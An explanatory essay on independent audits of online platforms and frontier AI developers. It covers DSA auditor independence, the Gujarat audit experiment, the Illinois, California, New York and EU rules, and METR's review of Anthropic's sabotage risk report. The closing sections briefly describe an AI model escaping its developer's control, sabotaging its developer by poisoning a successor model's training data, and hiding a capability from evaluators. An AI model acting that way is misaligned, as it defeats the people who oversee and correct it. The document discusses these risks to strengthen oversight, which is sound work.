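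Other tests can provide evidence on the fourth claim, soundness, by checking whether a safeguard works. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the controls that TikTok users have over their feeds by copying an account together with its history and using different controls on the copies. If their feeds diverged, the controls were a likely cause. Marking videos "Not Interested" was the most effective way to object to a topic, but the option was hard to find. After the accounts stopped using it, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of their feeds again. A company that relied on such a control to justify a low risk rating would have to explain this result.

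These tests have limits too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to repeat earlier tests and found that their results often held only for a short time, as the platform and its content changed. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok's explanations had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper. They also warn that small choices, such as session length, can change the result. Tests that simulate teenagers can show that their accounts receive videos about self-harm, but not how those videos affect real teenagers.

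### Asking for the company's data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. The first requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data, such as public posts and their view counts. The Commission fined X partly for failing to do this, and Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the decision limits how far platforms can restrict access.

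Second, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data, under rules that took effect in October 2025. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the request. The researchers must make their results freely available to the public.

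In the voice rooms example, public data would help little because the conversations are private. Researchers with internal data could test the third claim by recalculating the age filter's 97 per cent success rate. They could also test whether the company was right to call the remaining risk low by studying how often adults approached the children the filter missed.

ECNL doubts that data access will close the gaps it found, because some platforms may restrict access and many organisations lack the technical skills to analyse the data. Researchers also choose their own subjects, so they may never examine a doubtful figure in a risk assessment, whereas an auditor has to cover every applicable duty each year.

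## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the DSA, a platform hires and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the same work next year has a reason to be lenient with the client. Readers of the audit reports can't easily tell whether auditors are lenient, because there is rarely a known right answer to compare a conclusion with. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors measured factory pollution and researchers could have it measured again.

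### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Around 2009, factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The low price suggests that many auditors were skipping measurements.

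Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for the reform and left 240 under the old system. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
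- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

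Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare how often auditors wrongly reported a plant as compliant. The table also shows results for particles in boiler smoke, where "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
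| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, when re-measured | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of particle readings were above the limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more honestly when the plant had not chosen them and somebody might check their work. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, the effect was about as large as it was overall, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

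The plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts and often remained above it. Duflo and colleagues say the dirtiest plants cut the most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits probably changed the plants' behaviour only because a regulator was prepared to act on them.

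### How much of this applies to opinions on risk?

The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. There is some weaker evidence on pay for accuracy. When that pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a downward trend. Duflo and colleagues also expect the parts to depend on each other. For example, if plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still benefit an auditor even with re-checks.

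A bigger difficulty is that the experiment relied on repeatable readings. A college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. Some DSA conclusions can be checked in a similar way. A second auditor can count how many of YouTube's terms are missing in Maltese, or test whether switching off profiling changes the recommendations. But if two auditors disagree about whether a platform's "low" risk rating is appropriate, neither has a measurement that settles it.

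The misconduct may also differ. Auditors in Gujarat invented numbers. Nobody has shown that DSA auditors do this, and if they are lenient, they are more likely to accept a weak benchmark or choose an easy test.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison, because a rating is an opinion about a future risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies that two agencies had rated, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that the problem extends to judgements, although the study was not an experiment and the companies may have differed in other ways.

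### What the DSA's independence rules cover

Article 37(3) requires the auditor to be independent of the platform and free of conflicts of interest. It sets three specific limits:

- The firm must not have provided other services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must commit to providing none for 12 months afterwards.
- It must not have carried out the platform's DSA audits for more than ten consecutive years.
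- Its fee must not depend on the result.

The firm also needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics.

These rules prevent a firm from designing a platform's compliance system shortly before auditing it, but the firm can still sell the platform unrelated services. In the 2025 report that X published, BDO declares that it performs other assurance work and "related permissible professional services" for X. The first audits took place in 2024, so the limit on tenure cannot force any platform to change auditor until about 2034. Gujarat already had a much stricter limit of three years in a row, and false reporting was still common there.

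The ban on result-based fees covers only the current audit, so a platform can still decline to rehire a firm that wrote a critical report. The European Commission defines the auditor as the organisation that the audited company "has contracted", which leaves the choice of auditor to the company.

Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. BDO's contract with X is confidential, so the public version does not show the fee. BDO also had to assess its own independence as part of judging compliance with Article 37(3), and its conclusion was "positive".

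### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on a platform's systemic risk duties. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) responds to 37 numbered findings from that audit, many of which X accepted. For example, X repaired a faulty contact page and promised to publish the accuracy of its moderation, broken down by language.

X refused to introduce stronger age checks, but it gave reasons that a reader can assess. It argued that minors were a very small share of its users and that Commission guidelines were on the way. It also objected that FTI's suggested technical standard allowed the collection of extra personal data, which the DSA does not require.

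X answered both negative conclusions on systemic risk with an identical paragraph, saying it would wait for the Commission's decision. It listed no alternative measures. The open investigation is a weak reason for rejecting everything FTI recommended. FTI wanted X to assess the risks of each recommender system and measure whether its safeguards worked, and it is hard to see how any Commission decision could make either a mistake.

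X agreed terms with BDO on 26 March 2025, seven months into the next audited period. X had already replaced FTI when Holznagel cited FTI's audit that June as an example of how to do better.

Accounts of BDO's report differ. Albert stresses that BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation, while KPMG notes that X received only "positive" or "positive with comments" on individual obligations. Both descriptions are accurate, as BDO's own count shows:

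| BDO's treatment of the obligation | Number |
|---|---|
| No conclusion, because the Commission was investigating | 10 |
| "Positive with comments", although no event had triggered the duty | 14 |
| "Positive" or "positive with comments" on the rest | 51 |

X (2025) lists only the 14 untriggered duties as needing a response, so the other 51 apparently received a plain "positive". BDO made no recommendations, even though its overall opinion was negative. The ten duties it left open included those on which FTI had been most critical.

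Some of the improvement may be real. X had promised to add missing information to its transparency reports, which would have fixed faults that FTI found. The new conclusion on protecting minors is harder to explain. FTI had given X a negative conclusion because X accepted whatever age a user entered, and X then said it planned no new measures. BDO gave a "positive" for the period that began the day after FTI's ended. It reported asking staff about X's 2023 risk assessment and checking that X removed users under 13 and limited advertising to those under 18. It did not mention whether children could get past these measures by lying about their age. BDO also recorded no changes to the audited systems during the period. That can hardly be true of everything on X, but if the age checks did not change, X went from failing to passing because a different firm judged them.

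In its conclusion on record-keeping, BDO also reported that X had preserved its risk assessment for "at least three (3) years upon completion", but X had finished its first one less than two years earlier. BDO may have inspected a retention policy and worded the result badly, but the name of the document is blacked out, so readers can't check.

Auditors must take any previous audits into account, so FTI's audit should have been an obvious starting point for BDO. The part of BDO's risk analysis reserved for such information lists X's internal audits, the Commission's requests for information and X's answers, but not FTI's report. The list is not exhaustive, so BDO may still have read the report.

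### Did the criticism cost FTI the client?

Albert thinks X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold its opinions. BDO belongs to the industry group that recommends doing so. The timing fits Albert's explanation, but X did not explain the switch from FTI in its reply to BDO's audit. X may have found FTI too expensive, or been unhappy that FTI's report contradicted itself in places.

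Other platforms have kept critical auditors. Pornhub retained FTI after the firm's first negative conclusion on protecting minors. Nearly every service in the first round apparently had at least one negative conclusion, yet Albert found that only X and AliExpress had changed auditor by the second. But most of those conclusions concerned narrower matters than systemic risk, and a platform can accept a finding about missing translations more easily than one about how its service works. The only firm to fault a platform on systemic risk in the first round lost that client, and other auditors will have noticed, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

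Albert also reports that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. The case did not involve X or the DSA, but it shows that membership of a regulated profession does not guarantee honest work.

### A market with few firms

EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act. FTI and Holistic AI did the other two. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that the three large firms already had relationships with many of the companies they audited.

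The independence rules narrow the choice further. Suppose five firms can audit a large video platform, but two have advised it on DSA compliance in the past year. Only three are eligible, and one of those may be the auditor the platform wants to replace. Changing firms may also make little difference during an investigation, because the three large firms belong to the same industry group as BDO.

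Size can also protect an auditor. A global firm can survive losing one platform as a client, while a specialist with a single large client may not survive if a critical report leads that client to leave. But a global firm may also do tax or consulting work for the same client, so its total income from the client matters more than the audit fee alone.

### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

| Change | What it would address | What it would leave |
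|---|---|---|
| Mandatory rotation | A long, comfortable relationship with one client | The platform still picks the next firm |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The regulator needs enough qualified firms without conflicts |
| Pooled fees | Bargaining over price with the client | The platform can still shop around if it makes the choice |
| Random re-checks | Confidence that nobody will discover a false report | Judgements that nobody can measure again |
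| Public auditors | The need to win and keep clients | Dependence on the state's budget, skills and willingness to act |

Rotation is the most familiar of these. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* describes how the EU made rotation mandatory in financial auditing, where the four largest firms also dominated, and capped fees for other services. But mandatory rotation would not have constrained X, which changed auditors voluntarily. A short limit on an auditor's tenure could even help a platform, because a strict auditor would have to leave.

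Having a regulator assign the auditor deals with the problem more directly, and the Gujarat results support it, at least when combined with other changes. The Gujarat scheme would be hard to copy exactly, because an auditor there spent about three days a year at each plant, while FTI listed ten people on its audit of X and took more than five months. Drawing a new firm by lot every year would waste much of what the previous one had learned. A regulator could instead appoint a firm for three or four years and forbid the platform to dismiss it without permission.

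Pooled fees make most sense when auditors are also assigned. Platforms could pay into a fund that pays each auditor a set amount, high enough to cover proper testing. The Gujarat experiment did not test how to collect that money, because the plants in the reform paid nothing towards the audits.

Random re-checks would be less disruptive. If a second firm re-examined a random fifth of the obligations on each service, and the first auditor had wrongly passed five obligations, the second firm would have about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of re-examining at least one of them. The platform would have to preserve the evidence, and re-checks would work best on duties with an observable result. For risk ratings, they would still be useful for showing how often competent auditors disagree. Paying auditors to agree on those ratings would be a mistake, because the safest answer would be whatever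 most firms say.

Public auditors would have no client to please, but they can still be unreliable. Gujarat introduced private audits because its government inspections seemed to be failing. If the Commission audited platforms itself, it would lose an outside check on its own view of them, and the political pressures that slow its enforcement might slow its audits too.

### Do companies choose better?

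The main argument for letting platforms choose their auditors is that they know how their systems work and which firms have people who understand them. A regulator choosing by lot might send accountants who know little about machine learning to examine a recommender system. There are also few firms to choose from, whereas in Gujarat 42 audit firms, all with the same certificate, worked in the first year of the study, and more volunteered for the reform than the researchers needed.

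This is a good argument against a simple lottery but a weaker one for the present system, because a platform that knows which auditors are competent will usually also know which are lenient. A regulator could choose from several qualified firms that the platform proposes, which would use the platform's knowledge without giving it the final say.

The shortage of firms might also ease if the terms of the work changed. Auditors in Gujarat were keen to join a scheme that paid nearly twice the usual price, and some specialist firms might enter the DSA market if clients could not drop them over a critical report. This is speculation, and training people to audit recommender systems would take years anyway. But randomly re-checking a few obligations would need far less capacity than a second full audit, and a rule against dismissing an auditor without the regulator's approval would require no new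 firms.

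## What must frontier AI developers show an outside auditor?

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, so nobody has carried one out yet. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, and the EU relies mainly on outside testing of the models themselves.

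The Illinois law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes a chatbot's effect on teenagers' mental health, which a DSA auditor would have to consider.

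A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers need an audit, meaning those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California and New York use the same thresholds. None of the three laws covers an equally capable model trained below the computing threshold. California's law therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

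### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 of the Act. Under Section 10, a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased models from theft
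- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
- send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

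The auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reports serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the text is narrower.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit "relatively modest" because it tests whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether the model's safeguards are adequate. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before each release, how much the model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. It also promises to add safeguards if the model raises their success rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with web search alone. In the test, 10 of 50 people succeed with web search alone, and 14 of 50 succeed with the model. The increase is 8 points, so the developer releases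 the model without the extra safeguards.

An auditor can confirm that the framework exists, that the test took place before release and that the result was 8 points. But with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −9 to +25 points, so the real effect could be far above the 10-point threshold. Unless the framework sets a rule for handling this uncertainty, the developer has kept its promise. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the threshold was sensible.

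The ban on misleading statements may take the audit somewhat further than NYU suggests. If the developer in this example announced that tests had shown the model gave attackers no real help, an auditor checking Section 10 would have to consider whether that was misleading. The auditor would then have to examine whether the reported results were accurate, and perhaps part of the reasoning behind them. But the Act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it doesn't specify how deeply auditors should look.

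Cooley expects AI audits to include checking whether safeguards work. Under the Illinois Act, whether an audit does this depends largely on what the developer promised in its framework. If the developer promised to measure how often its safeguards fail, the auditor can check that it did, but if it promised only to consider whether they are adequate, minutes of a meeting might be enough to show that it did so.

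This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one existing commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer cannot break. A developer that promises three outside reviews and arranges two will have a deviation in its audit report, which it could have avoided by promising nothing specific. A developer can also change a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Auditors will need to check the dates of these changes, because a developer that skips a required test before a release has broken its framework even if it removes the test from the framework afterwards.

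### What access the auditor gets

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff, accessing computer systems or running the model, whereas DSA auditors have explicit rights to question staff and use test environments. An Illinois auditor could argue that the model is necessary material because rerunning an evaluation requires it, but a developer might reply that test records are enough.

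The developer can also impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict taking notes, copying documents and removing material. These limits are reasonable because a leaked file could contain instructions for getting past a safeguard. But auditors normally keep records so that they, or a reviewer, can later show what supported each conclusion. An auditor who read 300 test transcripts on site and kept no notes would find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

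Legal privilege could narrow access further. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege in the audit process, because audit findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits. X's first DSA auditor collected less evidence in some areas because X considered material privileged. Illinois legislators didn't specify whether developers must hand over privileged documents.

The Act also gives no instructions for an auditor who cannot get enough evidence. It requires the report to describe the audit's methods and "the nature of the information reviewed". This should help readers notice when evidence is missing, unless the developer redacts the description.

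### Who does the audit, and against what standard?

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nobody has written a generally accepted standard for auditing an AI safety framework. The Act doesn't set a level of assurance either, so one auditor might aim for the high confidence that the DSA requires while another makes only limited checks.

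The report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any "material deviations", but neither term is defined. Suppose a developer kept 39 of the 40 commitments in its framework but released one model without the promised biological-weapons test. That test may matter more than the other 39 commitments. A DSA auditor would give each obligation its own conclusion, and one failure would make the overall opinion negative. An Illinois auditor has more freedom to weigh failures by their importance, but also to excuse them.

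The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge of the framework and have enough authority. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers prepare with steps such as appointing a chief AI safety officer, giving a board committee oversight of catastrophic risk and documenting how staff escalate serious incidents. Auditors can check these steps more easily than a risk judgement, and first-round DSA auditors concentrated on similar evidence.

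As under the DSA, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the Act lacks the DSA's 12-month ban on related services and its ten-year limit on using the same firm. An auditor that earned most of its income from advising the developer might have a "financial interest" in it, but the Act does not define that term either.

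Few firms may qualify as auditors, because an auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may lack this expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers.

Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill partly for this reason, arguing that an audit duty was premature without certified auditors, agreed methods or accepted safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. NYU answers that the industry has until 2028 to prepare. That depends on somebody writing the missing methods, and the Act gives nobody that job, though NYU suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance. NYU also answers that auditors don't need agreed safety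 standards to check whether a company kept its own promises. This is sound, but it relies on the audit being narrow.

### Who sees the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and to the Attorney General. DSA platforms have three months to publish, but they send their regulators the complete report.

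DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no Illinois state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The Act's text supports this reading, since it says that the developer must give the two offices access to the report on request "with redactions". The New York State Legislature's earlier bill, *A. 6453*, had a nearly identical clause, but it gave that state's Attorney General access to the "unredacted" report.

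However, the Illinois Act also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two offices, along with any of the auditor's working papers that reach them. The legislators therefore apparently expected that the state might sometimes hold a full report. A developer could hand one over voluntarily, and the Attorney General could probably demand it as evidence in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so it should exist if a court asks for it.

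Redactions must be "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a promised test of its model's hacking ability, the developer might black out the finding on cybersecurity grounds. The Attorney General would then have to decide whether the redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted text. The Act would protect a safety employee from retaliation for reporting an improper redaction, but someone inside the company would have to be willing to report it.

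Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit or to follow one's own framework. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that needs an audit, a first penalty could reach 0.2 per cent of revenue. The DSA's maximum of 6 per cent would be $30 million for a company that size. A large developer could therefore find it cheaper to pay the Illinois penalty than to delay a release, although it might lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken its safety promises.

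### California and New York require disclosure

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require most of the documents that Illinois requires.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2028 | None | None |
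| What the framework must do | Describe the developer's approach | Describe the developer's approach | Describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives summaries of internal-use risks | Emergency management agency | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
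| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to report how far those third parties were involved with each new model. But the developer decides how much outside testing to arrange, and it could truthfully report that there was very little. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment".

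California, New York and Illinois have almost identical redaction rules. The developer makes the redactions, explains what kind of material it removed and why where it safely can, and keeps the removed text for five years. No official in any of the three states has to approve a redaction or automatically receives the missing passage. The state receives the summaries of internal-use risks confidentially, but the developer writes those too.

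New York came close to requiring a stricter audit than Illinois. As introduced in 2025, New York's bill A. 6453 contained two rules that the Illinois Act lacks. The first banned a developer from deploying a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The auditor would have checked compliance with this ban, which would have meant judging whether the developer's conclusion about risk was sound. The second required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, which would have made re-performance much easier.

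The amended RAISE Act omits the audit duty. NYU attributes this to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had sought audits in California too. New York's new office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks, but it is less clear that the office could use this power to order an audit.

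New York is still building the staff to enforce its law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's Attorney General set up a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

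### The EU's code asks for outside testing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

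Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip outside testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

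Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also see the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. This goes well beyond Illinois's "materials", because evaluators can run their own tests. But those tests cover the model, and the code doesn't require anyone to audit whether the developer followed its whole framework. It mentions external assurance of the developer's risk management only as something to use where appropriate.

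The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives more than the Illinois authorities do. By the time a model goes on sale in the EU, a signatory must send the office a report that justifies its decision to accept the remaining risks. The developer can redact this report only where national security law requires it, though the public may get just a summary. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality, or explain why there were none. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five clean samples would rule out only failure rates above about 45 per cent, but the office can use them to judge whether the questions were any good, and it can ask for more.

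The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, request access to a model and its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale when the duties began into compliance.

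### What the DSA adds for ChatGPT

OpenAI must also undergo a platform audit, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. Accounts differ on when its duties begin. The DSA gives a company four months from the day the Commission notifies it, and OpenAI's first risk assessment is due by the end of that period. The period ends on 31 December 2026 if the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of designation, and in January if it did so later. On the timetable that earlier platforms followed, the first audit would be due about a year after that and the public version by roughly the end of March 2028, around the time the first Illinois audits begin.

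It is debatable how much of the underlying model this audit will cover. Under the DSA, a service counts as a search engine if people can use it to look for information across more or less the whole web. ChatGPT easily fits this definition when it looks up news and summarises it, but OpenAI could argue that no search takes place when ChatGPT writes a poem or comforts someone without consulting the web. However, Article 34 covers risks from the design and functioning of the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The model writes the answers to searches, so it would be hard to assess the service properly without examining how the model behaves.

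Even on this broad reading, the duty applies only to the designated service. It doesn't cover OpenAI's sale of the same model to other companies for their own products, or its staff's use of an unreleased model to write code. Illinois and the EU's code are more relevant to those uses. The DSA covers a wider range of everyday harms, such as false information about an election or damage to a teenager's mental health.

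The DSA audit could also affect OpenAI's duties under the AI Act. The AI Act's preamble says that if a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, regulators should presume that the corresponding AI Act duties are fulfilled, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. A model escaping its developer's control during internal use is plausibly such a risk, so OpenAI would have difficulty using its DSA assessment of ChatGPT in place of all its frontier safety work.

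### Proposals for wider audits

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of the "Great American AI Act". Under the draft, according to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them. Licensing could keep out unqualified firms, and the government could threaten to revoke the licence of an auditor that did poor work, but developers would still hire their own auditors. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that requires officials to study a similar system.

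Illinois lets a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's own if the state has designated the federal one as substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal regime must include independent audits of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and its incident reporting. The Illinois audit doesn't cover incident reporting. California and New York allow a similar substitution, but only for incident reporting, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

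Wilson Sonsini also warns that the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the California and New York laws. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI relies on voluntary cooperation and opposes "overly burdensome regulation". But the firm is unsure whether a challenge will come, and the federal government had not challenged the other two laws when Illinois passed its own.

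A New York Senate bill would let auditors compare a developer's framework with standards the developer didn't write, rather than auditing the company only against its own promises. According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), the bill would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for these frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The bill has been in committee since May 2026, and New York would still need to require audits.

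In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the federal government go further, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab could examine models that staff use internally before any public release. They could also watch tests as they happen, whereas a yearly auditor has to rely on what the developer kept.

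David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by adding costs that smaller rivals can't afford. The criticism has some merit, because an audit costs a small company proportionally more. A $2 million audit would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one earning $20 billion. Developers below a revenue threshold like Illinois's would pay nothing, so the burden on small rivals would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold.

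## What have outside reviewers of AI safety evaluations been able to confirm?

With the first Illinois audits still more than a year away, the evidence comes from reviews that developers agreed to voluntarily, and from investigations of incidents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed outside assessments of frontier AI as they stood in December 2025. They found large gaps:

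- Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. A few, mainly government institutes, also saw chains of thought or internal documents.
- Developers' public reports sometimes left out the evaluator's name, and often the details of the method.
- Quality varied, and neither side usually published an account of how the harm it was testing for might come about.
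- Evaluators worked under individual, confidential contracts, with few common standards.
- Each assessment covered a single moment, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators check again.
- Evaluators concentrated on the models themselves. They rarely examined safeguards or how the company managed risk.
- Only a few developers took part, and evaluators depended on them for access and sometimes for money.

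The paper argues for much stricter audits, so its authors have a reason to stress the gaps. Three of them work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic as one of the first reviews to reach the lowest of its four proposed assurance levels, which it also calls "the peak of current practices".

### METR's first review of Anthropic

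The review examined Anthropic's own assessment of "sabotage" risk, the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025.

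METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes work done from 20 August to the end of October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant capability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

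METR tried to check those answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published, and that person did not substantially contradict the company. One interview is very weak evidence. By the same arithmetic as for an auditor's clean sample, if one randomly chosen employee has no objection, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 95 per cent of staff would have objected.

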